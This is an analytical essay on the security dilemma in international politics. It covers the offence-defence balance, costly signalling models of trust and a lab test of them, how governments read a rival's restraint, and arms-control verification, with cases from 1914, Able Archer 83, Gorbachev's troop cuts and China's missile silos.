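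Jervis places Europe before the First World War in both his most dangerous category and his safest. Its leaders remembered Prussia's quick victories of 1866 and 1870 and expected the next war to reward whoever attacked first. Trenches and machine guns in fact gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis thinks that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Leaders' beliefs about the balance between offence and defence can therefore matter more than the balance itself. But placing Europe in the safest category is questionable, because Jervis also writes that for most of the period between 1871 and 1914 nobody could have distinguished offensive from defensive weapons and strategies there.

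Diplomats spent years trying to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones at the disarmament conferences between the wars. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga thought this was hopeless, since the nature of a weapon depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that some weapons were clearly offensive and others clearly defensive, even if no sharp line divided the two. Fortifications and fixed guns cannot occupy a neighbour's land. Russia's railway gauge, wider than its neighbours', slowed any army that crossed the border in either direction. Most delegates agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker.

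France could have used tanks to stop the German advance of 1940, which seems to support Madariaga. Jervis answers by asking whether each side would have needed tanks if the other had none. France would not have, but Germany had no other way to break through the French lines. This is a better test than asking whether a weapon can be used for defence, because nearly every weapon can.

Even a peaceful state with defensive weapons available may want offensive ones. It may need them to recover lost territory, to end a war with an enemy that will not otherwise make peace, or to keep a promise to help an ally. After 1918, for example, France was committed to protecting countries in Eastern Europe and could do so only by attacking Germany. Such promises raise the share of peaceful states that buy offensive weapons, so an observer learns less about a state's intentions from a purchase.

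Strong defences can free a state's army to attack elsewhere, so they do not prove that the state is peaceful. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, Central European countries would see that France could not come to their aid, and they would change their policies.

Nuclear weapons reverse some of these labels, since a force that can only retaliate against cities is defensive. If both sides keep their missiles on submarines, either can build more without threatening the other's, because an attacker would not use those missiles to hunt submarines. Buying anti-submarine equipment is more of a warning sign, but even that is ambiguous. In the 1970s American planners wanted to protect shipping lanes to Europe from Soviet attack submarines, and equipment bought for that purpose might also have threatened the submarines that carried Soviet missiles.

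### What a convincing gesture must cost

In the second numerical example, 930 of the 1,000 rivals bought offensive weapons. Every aggressive state bought them, so the 70 that did not were all peaceful. Those 70 states showed they were peaceful by accepting a risk that no aggressor would accept. This is a costly signal, unlike a declaration of peaceful aims, which an aggressor can make just as easily.

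In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Andrew Kydd (2000) calls a state trustworthy if it would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than take advantage of it. His main result is that trustworthy states can use signals to reassure each other if they are willing to run greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present the model with simple numbers. Two states meet twice, and each time they choose simultaneously whether to cooperate, perhaps by limiting their weapons, or to compete. If both compete, each gets 0. If both cooperate, a trustworthy state gets 2 and an untrustworthy one gets 1. If only one cooperates, it gets −1, and its rival gets 1 if trustworthy and 2 if untrustworthy.

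The first meeting matters k times as much as the second. Each state knows its own character and believes the other is trustworthy with probability t.

An untrustworthy state might cooperate at the first meeting to appear trustworthy. This lowers its payoff at that meeting by k whatever the rival does, from 2k to k if the rival cooperates and from 0 to −k if the rival competes. If the rival is trustworthy, the pretence succeeds and the untrustworthy state gains 2 by exploiting the rival at the second meeting. The expected gain is 2t, so pretending is not worthwhile if k is greater than 2t.

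A trustworthy state also takes a risk by cooperating first. If its rival is trustworthy too, the state gains k compared with competing, and another 2 at the second meeting because the two now trust each other. If the rival is untrustworthy, the state loses k. If t is the probability that the rival is trustworthy, cooperating is worthwhile when t(k + 2) is at least (1 − t)k. When t is below one half, this means k can be no larger than 2t/(1 − 2t).

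When the importance of the first meeting falls between these two limits, only trustworthy states cooperate at it, so cooperating proves that a state is trustworthy. If t is one third, the limits are 0.67 and 2. Below the lower limit, some untrustworthy states also cooperate, which makes cooperation much weaker evidence of trustworthiness. Above the upper limit, even trustworthy states do not dare to cooperate.

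The upper limit is always above the lower one, because an untrustworthy state that cooperates gives up a chance to exploit its rival, and a trustworthy state does not want that chance. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd therefore claimed that peaceful states can come to cooperate however little they trust each other at the start, as long as they begin with something small enough.

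But the range gets very narrow when trust is low. If t is one tenth, it runs from 0.2 to 0.25. Aggressors might also agree to a first step of 0.15, while a step of 0.3 would be too dangerous for anyone to take. To choose a step within the range, a government would have to know quite accurately what its rival believed and what the rival could gain by cheating, both of which are hard for a frightened government to judge.

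Cooperative gestures include cutting military spending, passing up an easy opportunity to expand, and joining institutions that limit what a state can do. According to the model in *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity*, a state that reliably rewards such gestures gives hostile states more reason to fake them. A state that rewards cooperation less readily learns more about its rival, but it loses the short-term benefits of cooperating with hostile states.

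### Whether a fearful state can afford the gesture

Kydd's conclusion contradicts offensive realism. Realists generally think states compete because no higher authority protects them. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the offensive realist John Mearsheimer argued that states can never be sure of each other's intentions and should therefore seek as much power as they can get. Defensive realists, such as Charles Glaser, think seeking power often frightens others into arming, so a state may be safer if it holds back.

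Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that defensive realists have underestimated the danger of restraint. A state must usually make itself more vulnerable to attack to show that it is peaceful. The states that most need to reassure others are often the least able to do so safely.

Montgomery argues that an advantage for defence does not solve this problem, even though it lets a well-protected state give up some weapons safely. When defence is easy, aggressive states buy defensive weapons too, so buying them reveals little about a state's motives. Suppose that 95 percent of fearful states and 90 percent of aggressive ones rely on defensive weapons. An observer who thought there was a 30 percent chance that a rival was aggressive would lower that estimate only to 29 percent after seeing it rely on defensive weapons. To be convincing, the rival would have to make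 much larger concessions, which would again expose it to attack. Montgomery concludes that states can safely reveal their motives only when offensive and defensive forces look different and neither attack nor defence has the advantage.

This is a serious objection to the idea that Jervis's safest combination makes motives easy to read, but a weaker one to his claim that the combination is safe. If defence is strong enough, a state can be safe without knowing its rival's aims, because the rival could not conquer it.

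Kydd's model partly addresses the harder cases. A state can show peaceful intentions without making itself helpless by offering a small concession, seeing what happens and then offering a larger one. Jervis likewise thought that peace between satisfied states depends heavily on breaking large bargains into small ones. This approach works for troop numbers, which a government can reduce a little at a time. It works less well for a single base or weapon that is crucial to a state's defence, because giving up half of it may be impossible.

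### Intentions that change

Even a perfect signal reveals only what a state wants now. Mearsheimer and another offensive realist, Sebastian Rosato, stress that a peaceful state may become hostile later, and Jervis likewise wrote that leaders cannot bind their successors. Suppose a costly signal reduces the estimated chance that a rival is aggressive from 30 percent to 5. If a peaceful government has a 3 percent chance of turning aggressive each year and never turns back, the estimate will return to 30 percent after ten years, while missiles and submarines can stay in service much longer.

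A rival's choice of forces can be a useful signal today even if the rival may become dangerous in ten years. If offensive forces look different from defensive ones and take years to build, a newly aggressive rival will give some warning before it can attack. A state can then keep its own forces small and expand them when the warning comes. This argument fails if the rival can build quickly or in secret, or if it already has forces suited to both attack and defense.

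Glaser replies that arming is risky too. Suppose a state that shows restraint loses nothing against a peaceful rival and 100 against an aggressive one, while a state that arms starts a race and loses 40 against either. Arming is better only if the rival is more than 40 percent likely to be aggressive. A state should therefore arm if it had reached the 79 percent estimate, but not if it had reached 32 percent. A state that always assumed the worst would arm even if the chance were 1 percent, accepting a loss of 40 to avoid an expected loss of 1.

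Offensive realists can answer that 100 is far too low, because losing a war may mean the end of the state. If the loss is 4,000, 1 percent is enough to justify arming. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how badly a state could suffer by trusting the wrong rival. Jervis thought this was why Britain, behind the Channel, could take a relaxed view of European quarrels after the Napoleonic Wars while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not.

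Rosato (2026) takes the pessimistic position further in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. The 1930s are a difficult case for the first claim, because after Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other built more weapons. Each had formed a view of the other's intentions and was relying on it, even if, as an offensive realist could say, they merely feared Germany more.

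### What weapons can show

The simplest objection to inferring a state's aims from its arms is that aggressors will hide what they want. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, agrees with the offensive realists that military posture is an unreliable signal of intent. An aggressive state has every reason to look harmless until it is ready, and it can often use forces bought for defence to attack. For example, attackers need mobile forces to exploit a breakthrough, and defenders need them to reinforce threatened parts of the line.

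Blagden nonetheless rejects the offensive realists' view that the offence-defence balance is unimportant. He thinks it affects whether a state that already wants to attack believes it can succeed. In 1940 the German army conquered France fairly easily across land borders but could not cross the Channel. Hitler's aims and weapons were the same in both cases, so the difference was due to geography. On this view, governments should study the balance to find out when they are in danger and look elsewhere for evidence of what their rivals want. Blagden does not rule out that other kinds of signal may reveal intentions.

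Concealment does more to weaken the case for trusting a rival that buys no offensive weapons than the case for suspecting one that does. In the first numerical example, 90 percent of aggressive states bought offensive weapons. Suppose that half of those buyers now hold off in order to look peaceful. The chance that a buyer is aggressive falls from 79 percent to 66, so a purchase is still strong evidence of aggression. The chance that a state that buys nothing is aggressive rises from under 5 percent to 21.

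Certainty about a rival's motives may not be enough for peace either. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) models two states that can each be certain that both are trustworthy but have slightly different information about whether attack has the advantage. Under the paper's assumptions, neither state ever cooperates, however accurate its information is. This follows from the kind of chain reasoning that Chassang and Padró i Miquel applied to war, which here starts from situations in which competing is the only sensible choice. The result is extreme partly because the model contains no situation in which a state would cooperate whatever its rival did, so no similar chain of reasoning can start there and lead to cooperation.

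In many versions of this model, letting the two states talk first does not help. Yoder and Haynes point out that the model allows only talk that requires no sacrifice, so it does not refute Kydd, whose argument is about signals that do. The model does show that a state may need to reassure its rival about military technology as well as its motives.

### A laboratory test of reassurance

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model at Purdue University with 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. In each game the computer paired players at random and assigned each the type "trustworthy" or "untrustworthy". Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds. They played the two meetings for money, with payoffs from nothing to a dollar in the same pattern as the numbers above. The first meeting mattered between 0.2 and 2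 times as much as the second. Between meetings, players guessed their partner's type, said how confident they were, and earned 50 cents if the guess was right.

As Kydd predicted, cooperating in the first meeting was a stronger sign of trustworthiness when that meeting mattered more. Trustworthy players made up less than 60 percent of those who cooperated in it when it mattered least, and nearly 85 percent when it mattered most. But when it mattered most, many trustworthy players were unwilling to risk cooperating. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first meeting was moderately important.

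However, trustworthy pairs cooperated much less often than the model predicted. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicted that every trustworthy pair would cooperate at the second meeting. Taking all levels of trust together, the highest cooperation rate for any size of first meeting was just over 40 percent. Even with trust at two thirds, where the model predicts that trustworthy players need no reassurance, the highest rate was 54 percent.

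Players cooperated less when initial trust was low. When the chance of a trustworthy partner was one third, 60 to 80 percent of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate at the second meeting, even after a first meeting of middling importance. Two of the first-meeting sizes tested, 0.8 and 1, fell within the range where Kydd's model predicts that cooperation should be perfectly convincing. The model implies that this range shrinks as trust falls, but these players had trouble cooperating even within it.

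Pessimism seems to explain part of the shortfall. Trustworthy players competed at the first meeting 43 percent of the time in situations where cooperating would have earned them more on average. In one such situation, cooperating was worth 91 cents and competing 65. Some of these players may have disliked risk. But in situations where a cooperative first move should have been a reliable signal, those who had competed also guessed their partner's type correctly less often, 65 percent of the time compared with 79 percent for those who had cooperated. Seeing a partner cooperate also increased trust less among the players who had competed.

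Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is wrong about what rational states must do, but may describe how some people behave. The other players did take the risk, so worst-case thinking looks more like a trait of certain decision-makers than something international politics forces on everyone. Whether a peaceful gesture succeeds may therefore depend on who is in office on the other side.

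Experienced officials might read signals better than students do, but their task would also be harder. The students knew the exact payoffs and chance of meeting a trustworthy partner, while a government has to estimate both from evidence that its rival may have arranged for it to see.

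## Why a rival's restraint is hard to interpret

In May 1956 the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, said he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs. Ole Holsti studied Dulles's public statements in *The Belief System and National Images* (1962) and found that he tended to attribute friendlier Soviet behaviour to weakness or failure. Dulles was therefore unlikely to see almost any Soviet concession as a sign of good intentions.

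Yet Dulles had a point, because a state that holds back may be peaceful, but it may also be too poor to arm, afraid of its rival, waiting for a better moment or building weapons in secret. These explanations call for different responses, but they can look the same on the day of the announcement.

### What would tell the explanations apart

| Why the state holds back | Evidence that would show it | How a buildup hides the evidence |
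|---|---|---|
| It is peaceful | It passes up gains it could make at little risk | Its rivals' new forces leave few such gains |
| It is weak | It arms once its economy recovers | A frightened peaceful state does the same |
| It is deterred | It is careful where its rival is strong and pushes where its rival is weak | Its rival becomes strong everywhere |
| It is waiting | It keeps its factories, designs and trained crews ready | A peaceful state keeps them too, in case it has to catch up |
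| It is arming in secret | Spies or inspectors find hidden work | Peaceful states also shut inspectors out, for fear of attack |

Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 rivals are aggressive and 700 are peaceful, and that attack is much easier than defence. Only 10 percent of the peaceful states, or 70, can then safely hold back. If 10 percent of the aggressive states, or 30, also hold back to look harmless, the chance that a restrained state is aggressive is 30 in 100, the same as before the observer saw any restraint.

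If defence were easier, 90 percent of the peaceful states might be able to hold back. The restrained states would then include 630 peaceful ones and the same 30 pretenders, so the chance that a restrained state was aggressive would fall below 5 percent. Restraint would be better evidence of peaceful intentions only because more peaceful states could safely hold back, since the aggressors would behave as before.

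Successful deterrence can also make a rival's restraint less informative. Suppose that 90 percent of the peaceful states hold back, and that the observer's missiles frighten 90 percent of the aggressive ones into holding back too. Then 630 peaceful states and 270 aggressive ones hold back, so the estimated chance that a restrained rival is aggressive is 30 percent again. The observer is safer because few aggressors are arming, but it can't tell which of the restrained states would still hold back if it reduced the threat.

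### Leaders watch behaviour, intelligence services count weapons

Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) compares how leaders and intelligence services judge a rival's aims, using more than 30,000 documents about three cases: British views of Nazi Germany, and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. Leaders mostly judged a rival by its behaviour and their own impressions from meetings, while intelligence services mostly looked at its weapons.

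Intelligence services spend most of their effort tracking weapons, so they also judge a rival's aims by its weapons. Leaders are more impressed by meeting the person who commands the missiles than by a table of missile numbers. People in the same government can therefore read the same restraint in opposite ways. If a rival leaves a foreign war but keeps modernising its missiles, the president may see a change that intelligence analysts miss.

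Neither method worked well for judging Hitler. After meeting him in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed a man who "could be relied upon". In January 1939 Chamberlain questioned Germany's need for more weapons, but he still trusted assurances from Berlin until German troops marched into Czechoslovakia in March. Britain's Chiefs of Staff, who counted weapons, had estimated in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942.

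Yarhi-Milo also found circular reasoning in the American estimates. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet aims to project how many weapons Moscow would build, and then used the projection to infer Soviet aims. An analyst who does this can't learn much from restraint, because the forecast is based on the same assumption of hostility it is supposed to test.

Her evidence on leaders is stronger than her evidence on British intelligence, because judging German politics was the Foreign Office's job and the Chiefs of Staff had little reason to attempt it. All three cases also concern democracies assessing dictatorships, and she does not ask which observers were right.

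### Taking credit for a rival's restraint

Jervis described a related bias in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). When a rival does what a government wants, the government tends to overestimate its own influence. It knows every detail of the pressure it applied but little about the arguments inside the rival's cabinet, and taking credit is flattering. When the rival does something unwelcome, the government blames the rival's character and overlooks its own provocations.

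Together, these habits let suspicion rise but not fall. When peaceful states seldom buy offensive weapons, a purchase can raise the estimated chance that a rival is aggressive from 30 to 79 percent, as in the earlier example. If the rival later passes up an equally revealing purchase, the estimate should return to 30 percent. A government that thinks its own threats caused the restraint will leave the estimate at 79 percent and conclude that it should keep making threats.

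Yarhi-Milo cites a special estimate from 1986 in which American intelligence judged that Mikhail Gorbachev's early diplomacy sought better relations mainly because he was worried about Reagan's missile defence programme. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, wrote in 1990 that Gorbachev had given the United States exactly the missile treaty it wanted, but that this did not mean the Soviet Union had abandoned its aggressive designs.

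Reagan also credited himself with a change in Soviet behaviour, but he drew the opposite conclusion and took it as a sign of sincerity. He had given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and in late 1987 some of them began to receive exit permits. Moscow gave up little by issuing the permits, so they were weak evidence by the standards of costly signalling. However, American missiles were also an unlikely reason for issuing them.

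Pressure sometimes works, so a government that credits its pressure for a rival's restraint may be right. It can check by looking at how the rival behaves on issues the pressure doesn't affect, where a rival that is merely deterred has no reason to be accommodating.

### Able Archer and the war that did not start

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) retells the exercise's script, in which fighting between the superpowers' clients in Yemen, Syria and Iran drew in the superpowers themselves, and a Soviet offensive then took Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. Actual relations were also bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and American missiles that could hit Soviet targets within minutes were about to arrive in West Germany. Since 1981,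 Soviet intelligence had been running a project, RYaN, to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise attack.

During the exercise, American intelligence received reports that Soviet forces had gone on nuclear alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, chose not to respond, and The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* suggests that his decision may have prevented an accidental nuclear war. Jones (2008), in *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation*, calls the wider crisis a "dangerous and secret nuclear confrontation". A 1990 American review concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger without realising it.

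The case against a war scare is that Soviet observers were not particularly alarmed. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" at the time and that the Warsaw Pact watched the exercise calmly. American analysts similarly judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not really expect an imminent war. Some of the alarming accounts were also careless. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter to the journal *Survival*, corrects one that had the exercise starting on 2 November, a date contradicted by a US Air Force report written soon afterwards.

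The absence of a Soviet attack does little to settle the dispute. Suppose a historian thinks there was an even chance that Soviet leaders were badly frightened. The historian also thinks that frightened leaders would have held back 95 times in 100, and calm ones every time. Knowing that no attack came should then lower the historian's estimate that the leaders were frightened from 50 percent to only about 49.

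Miles's argument is strong on RYaN, because a warning system that barely worked could not have produced much warning. It is weaker on the beliefs of the few men around Yuri Andropov, the dying Soviet leader, because most records of their discussions remain closed. Perroots had far less evidence than Miles and could not know whether the Soviet alert was a precaution or preparation for an attack. An American alert would also have made a frightened Soviet commander more afraid.

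### What Gorbachev gave up

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men, whatever the West did. It would also withdraw and disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Assault troops and their river-crossing equipment would leave Eastern Europe too.

The choice of units made this cut better evidence than the one Dulles dismissed. Soviet economic trouble could explain why Gorbachev wanted a smaller army, but not why he would give up forces needed to invade West Germany, which an aggressor pretending to be harmless would have kept. Disbanded divisions take years to rebuild, so the plan also made little sense for a government waiting for a chance to attack. Western observers could also check that the tanks left.

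Yet Reagan had already changed his mind before the speech. By Yarhi-Milo's account, he and his secretary of state, George Shultz, were persuaded that spring and summer by the ongoing Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and by Gorbachev's proposals for contested elections, secret ballots and independent courts. Four summit meetings had also convinced Reagan that he could trust Gorbachev, though personal impressions can mislead, as Chamberlain's good impression of Hitler did.

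American intelligence analysts reacted more slowly. They had not foreseen the cuts, and the announcement alone did not change their view of the military balance. In January 1989, Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the new president, George H. W. Bush, said that the Cold War was not over. The analysts revised their view late that year, after the withdrawals had begun, but in an estimate published five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

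The cuts therefore persuaded the doubters mainly once they were under way, and alongside Gorbachev's decision not to use force to save Eastern Europe's communist governments. Weinberger never accepted any of this as proof. Gorbachev's actions were costly signals in Kydd's sense, but Kydd assumes that observers will recognise such signals.

### China's pledge and its silos

A state that makes a no-first-use pledge promises to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. China made this pledge on the day of its first nuclear test in 1964 and has often repeated it. The Soviet Union made one in 1982, but few Western officials believed it, and Russia dropped it in 1993. A state gives up almost nothing by making such a pledge, or any other declaration of peaceful aims.

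For decades, China's nuclear forces made its no-first-use promise more believable. China had few missiles that could reach the United States and stored most of its warheads separately from its missiles, so it could not have launched a large attack quickly. Such a force might not have survived an American first strike, and China's acceptance of that risk was better evidence of its intentions than the promise itself.

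In 2021 researchers studying commercial satellite images found about 300 missile silos under construction in three new fields in China. A missile in a silo can stand ready with its warhead attached, and it can be used in a first strike or in retaliation. The silos therefore weakened some of the evidence for China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, but they did not show that China meant to break it.

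At least two explanations fit the growth of China's arsenal. The peaceful one is that China feared an attack could destroy its weapons. If it hides 100 missiles among 300 silos, an attacker that doesn't know which silos are full, and aims two warheads at each, needs 600 warheads, or six for every missile. The other explanation is that China wants to be able to threaten nuclear use in a war over Taiwan, since a government with that aim would also want a larger force that was ready to fire.

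China's new early-warning system is similarly ambiguous. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi note that it could allow China to launch its missiles before an incoming attack destroyed them, which would still be retaliation. They also warn that China might mistake an American missile test for an attack and use nuclear weapons first while believing it was keeping its promise not to. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that argues for nuclear cooperation with both China and Russia, describes the two countries as having adopted more aggressive nuclear postures.

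Outsiders could judge the pledge better if they knew how many silos were full and where the warheads were. But the same information could help an attacker destroy a force that relies on empty silos for protection.

### When inspectors learn too much

Inspections must reveal enough to catch a state that cheats, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) is about this conflict, which it calls the transparency-security trade-off.

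In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other rewards it for not doing so. Let λ be the chance that a year of secret work succeeds, k its cost, and G how much better off the cheater is with the finished weapon than if it is caught. Let S be the most that the other side can offer for compliance, out of what both save by not racing or fighting, and τ the chance that monitoring detects a year's work. If next year counts as much as this one, the state complies when

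[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The left-hand side is the reward multiplied by the chance that the cheater loses it, either because the weapon appears or because monitors find the work. If λ is 0.1, k is 1, G is 100 and S is 20, monitors must have at least a 39 percent chance of detecting a year's cheating. If the weapon is worth 150 instead, the minimum rises to 67 percent.

Suppose the inspecting side would learn enough to make an attack worthwhile once detection passed 60 percent. In the first case, any detection level from 39 to 60 percent is acceptable to both sides. In the second, no level is acceptable to both, so the two states arm even though both would have preferred a deal.

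Without the trade-off, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, because the two sides can agree to more inspection instead of relying on trust. An aggressive state will also comply if it expects to be caught cheating, so compliance is weak evidence of a state's motives. Inspections can rule out secret arming, but they can't show whether a state is peaceful, deterred or waiting for a better opportunity.

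Iraq suffered heavily because its restraint was misread. Saddam Hussein had no banned weapons left to hide, but he obstructed inspectors, and American officials saw this as proof that he was hiding weapons. The usual explanation for the obstruction is that he wanted to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue instead that he was protecting himself. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, and the inspectors wanted to visit the palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

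A state may also refuse inspection to hide its weakness. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks of war material had become. France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to help it against Germany.

### The agreements that escaped

Some treaties avoided the trade-off by limiting things that the other side could see. The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 capped large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon learn of any new one. The treaties held down spending on such ships for more than a decade. The same governments could not agree on limits for aircraft or armies, because civilian factories and trained reservists could quickly serve in a war.

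Satellites later revealed missile silos to rivals, as spies and newspapers had revealed battleships. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on nuclear forces that would have needed inspections, and the talks failed. By 1972 both superpowers could count silos from orbit, and they signed SALT I, which limited missile launchers.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles that travelled on trucks, which made them easy for satellites to lose. In the early 1980s the United States had demanded inspections at any time and in any place, but it then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. The final treaty gave inspectors narrower access. At one missile factory, they could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of a banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile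 decided that their generals' objections to inspection had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting military power.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran let inspectors into reactors and enrichment plants but gave them no easy access to military bases. Critics saw this as a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman argue that Iran could not safely have opened the bases to a country that might bomb them. The attacks since June 2025 make that fear easier to understand, but also show that an attacker can find plenty of targets among the civilian plants.

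By Coe and Vaynman's count, the arms races they studied made up almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Their cases show that the trade-off was often an obstacle to agreement, but not that removing it would have been enough to produce one. A government that wants to overtake its rival may reject a treaty even if it could verify compliance perfectly. Coe and Vaynman reply that such a government should still prefer to get what it wants without paying for the weapons, but this assumes that the rival would concede the same advantage in negotiations.

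A neutral inspection agency could in principle report only whether a state was complying. But both sides would have to believe that no intelligence service had recruited its staff, which is harder to guarantee after the weapons inspections in Iraq. Better sensors are more promising because they reduce what a state has to let foreigners see.

A treaty that escapes the trade-off may still not last. Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s, and the United States left the Iran agreement in 2018. It left the INF Treaty the following year, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, the Open Skies Treaty and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe had also fallen out of use before Russia suspended New START's transparency measures in 2023. Each of these agreements had let governments check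 a rival's restraint without guessing its motives.

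## Military plans that demand fast and irreversible action

Treaties and inspections help governments that have months to judge a rival's intentions, but some military plans leave them only hours or minutes. Such a plan loses value with every hour of delay, and nobody can undo its steps. Bombers that take off on a doubtful warning can turn back. A ballistic missile may be destroyed if it stays in its silo for another twenty minutes, but nobody can recall it after launch.

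### What haste costs

A plan that demands fast and irreversible action leaves less time to check the evidence of an attack. For example, sensors might catch 99 percent of attacks and give a false alarm on one day in 1,000, while the chance of an attack on an ordinary day might be one in a million. A million such days would bring, on average, one attack and about 1,000 false alarms, so about 999 in 1,000 alarms would be false.

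In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack that day might be one in 1,000. Over a million such days, the sensors would catch 990 of 1,000 attacks and raise 999 false alarms, so an alarm would be about as likely to be true as false. That is about 500 times as likely to be true as before, even though the sensors are no better, because an attack was more likely to begin with. A government that exaggerates its rival's hostility will therefore trust its alarms too much.

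A few more minutes can allow a second sensor to confirm or contradict the first. If the second sensor is of the same quality and also reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises from about 50 percent to 99.9 percent. If it detects nothing, the chance falls to about 1 percent. These figures assume that the sensors fail for different reasons, because two sensors that share a faulty computer will make the same mistake. False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, since both sides are moving forces and operators are watching for signs of attack. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, a single alarm would be correct only 9 percent of the time.

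Such plans also take away a government's later options. Once it has fired its missiles, it can no longer ask its rival for an explanation, accept a ceasefire or back down. In Powell's version of the crisis game, the option to back down kept the peace.

Preparing such a plan also looks like preparing to attack. Governments in a crisis move troops forward, send bombers towards their holding points and tighten the security of their communications. Hermann pointed out in *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations* in the late 1980s that each side may regard these steps as ordinary precautions when it takes them and as signs of attack when its rival does. Alerts are hard to reverse because the side that stands down first is temporarily more vulnerable. By the time Hermann wrote, the United States had raised the alert level of its forces worldwide three times, most recently in 1973,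 but the Soviet Union had never responded with a full alert. Hermann worried that the Soviet Union would do so next time because it had caught up in nuclear strength.

### July 1914

The First World War is the classic case of military plans that left politicians too little time. On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. After Germany promised its support, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July. Russia backed Serbia, and France was Russia's ally.

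| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24–25 July | Russia decides to begin secret preparations for mobilisation |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | Russia orders partial mobilisation, against Austria-Hungary only |
| 30 July | Germany urges Austria-Hungary to negotiate; Russia orders general mobilisation |
| 31 July | Germany demands that Russia stop |
| 1 August | Germany and France mobilise; Germany declares war on Russia |
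| 4 August | German troops invade Belgium; Britain declares war on Germany |

To mobilise, a government called up its reservists and sent them to the frontier by train, following timetables that staff officers had spent years preparing. Germany could do this faster than Russia, and its Schlieffen Plan relied on that lead. Most of the army would go west through Belgium and defeat France in about six weeks, while a small force held the east. The main force would then turn against Russia. If Russia began preparing first, each day that Germany waited left it less time to defeat France.

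Germany, unlike the other powers, could not mobilise and then wait behind its borders, because its plan required troops to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège at the start of the war, before the Belgians could strengthen it. On 1 August, after a misleading report from London that France might stay neutral, Kaiser Wilhelm II asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that it was impossible to improvise the deployment of so many men. The year before, the general staff had stopped updating its plan for a war against Russia alone.

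Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, traces these plans to the mistaken faith in attack that Jervis also described. Every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913. The French general Ferdinand Foch even argued that faster-firing guns helped the attacker. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000, they fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders when each man fires once a minute, and 10,000 more when each fires ten times. But the attackers still have only twice the defenders' firepower, and Foch ignored that they are running across open ground while the defenders are in trenches.

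In Van Evera's account, the reward for moving first depends on how secretly a state can mobilise, how far a secret start would change the ratio of forces, and how much territory that change would let it take or hold. If any of these is zero, there is no reason to hurry. In 1914 leaders thought all three were substantial. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, told his cabinet that each day's delay in calling up reservists would mean abandoning ten to twelve miles of France. On 30 July Moltke urged Austria-Hungary to mobilise because "every hour of delay makes the situation worse". Van Evera concludes that Russia and France mobilised preemptively. He admits that there is little direct evidence of their motives and that he inferred them partly from what leaders believed.

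German intelligence noticed Russia's secret preparations within days. As a result, Russia gained less of a lead than it had hoped, and German generals had a new reason for alarm.

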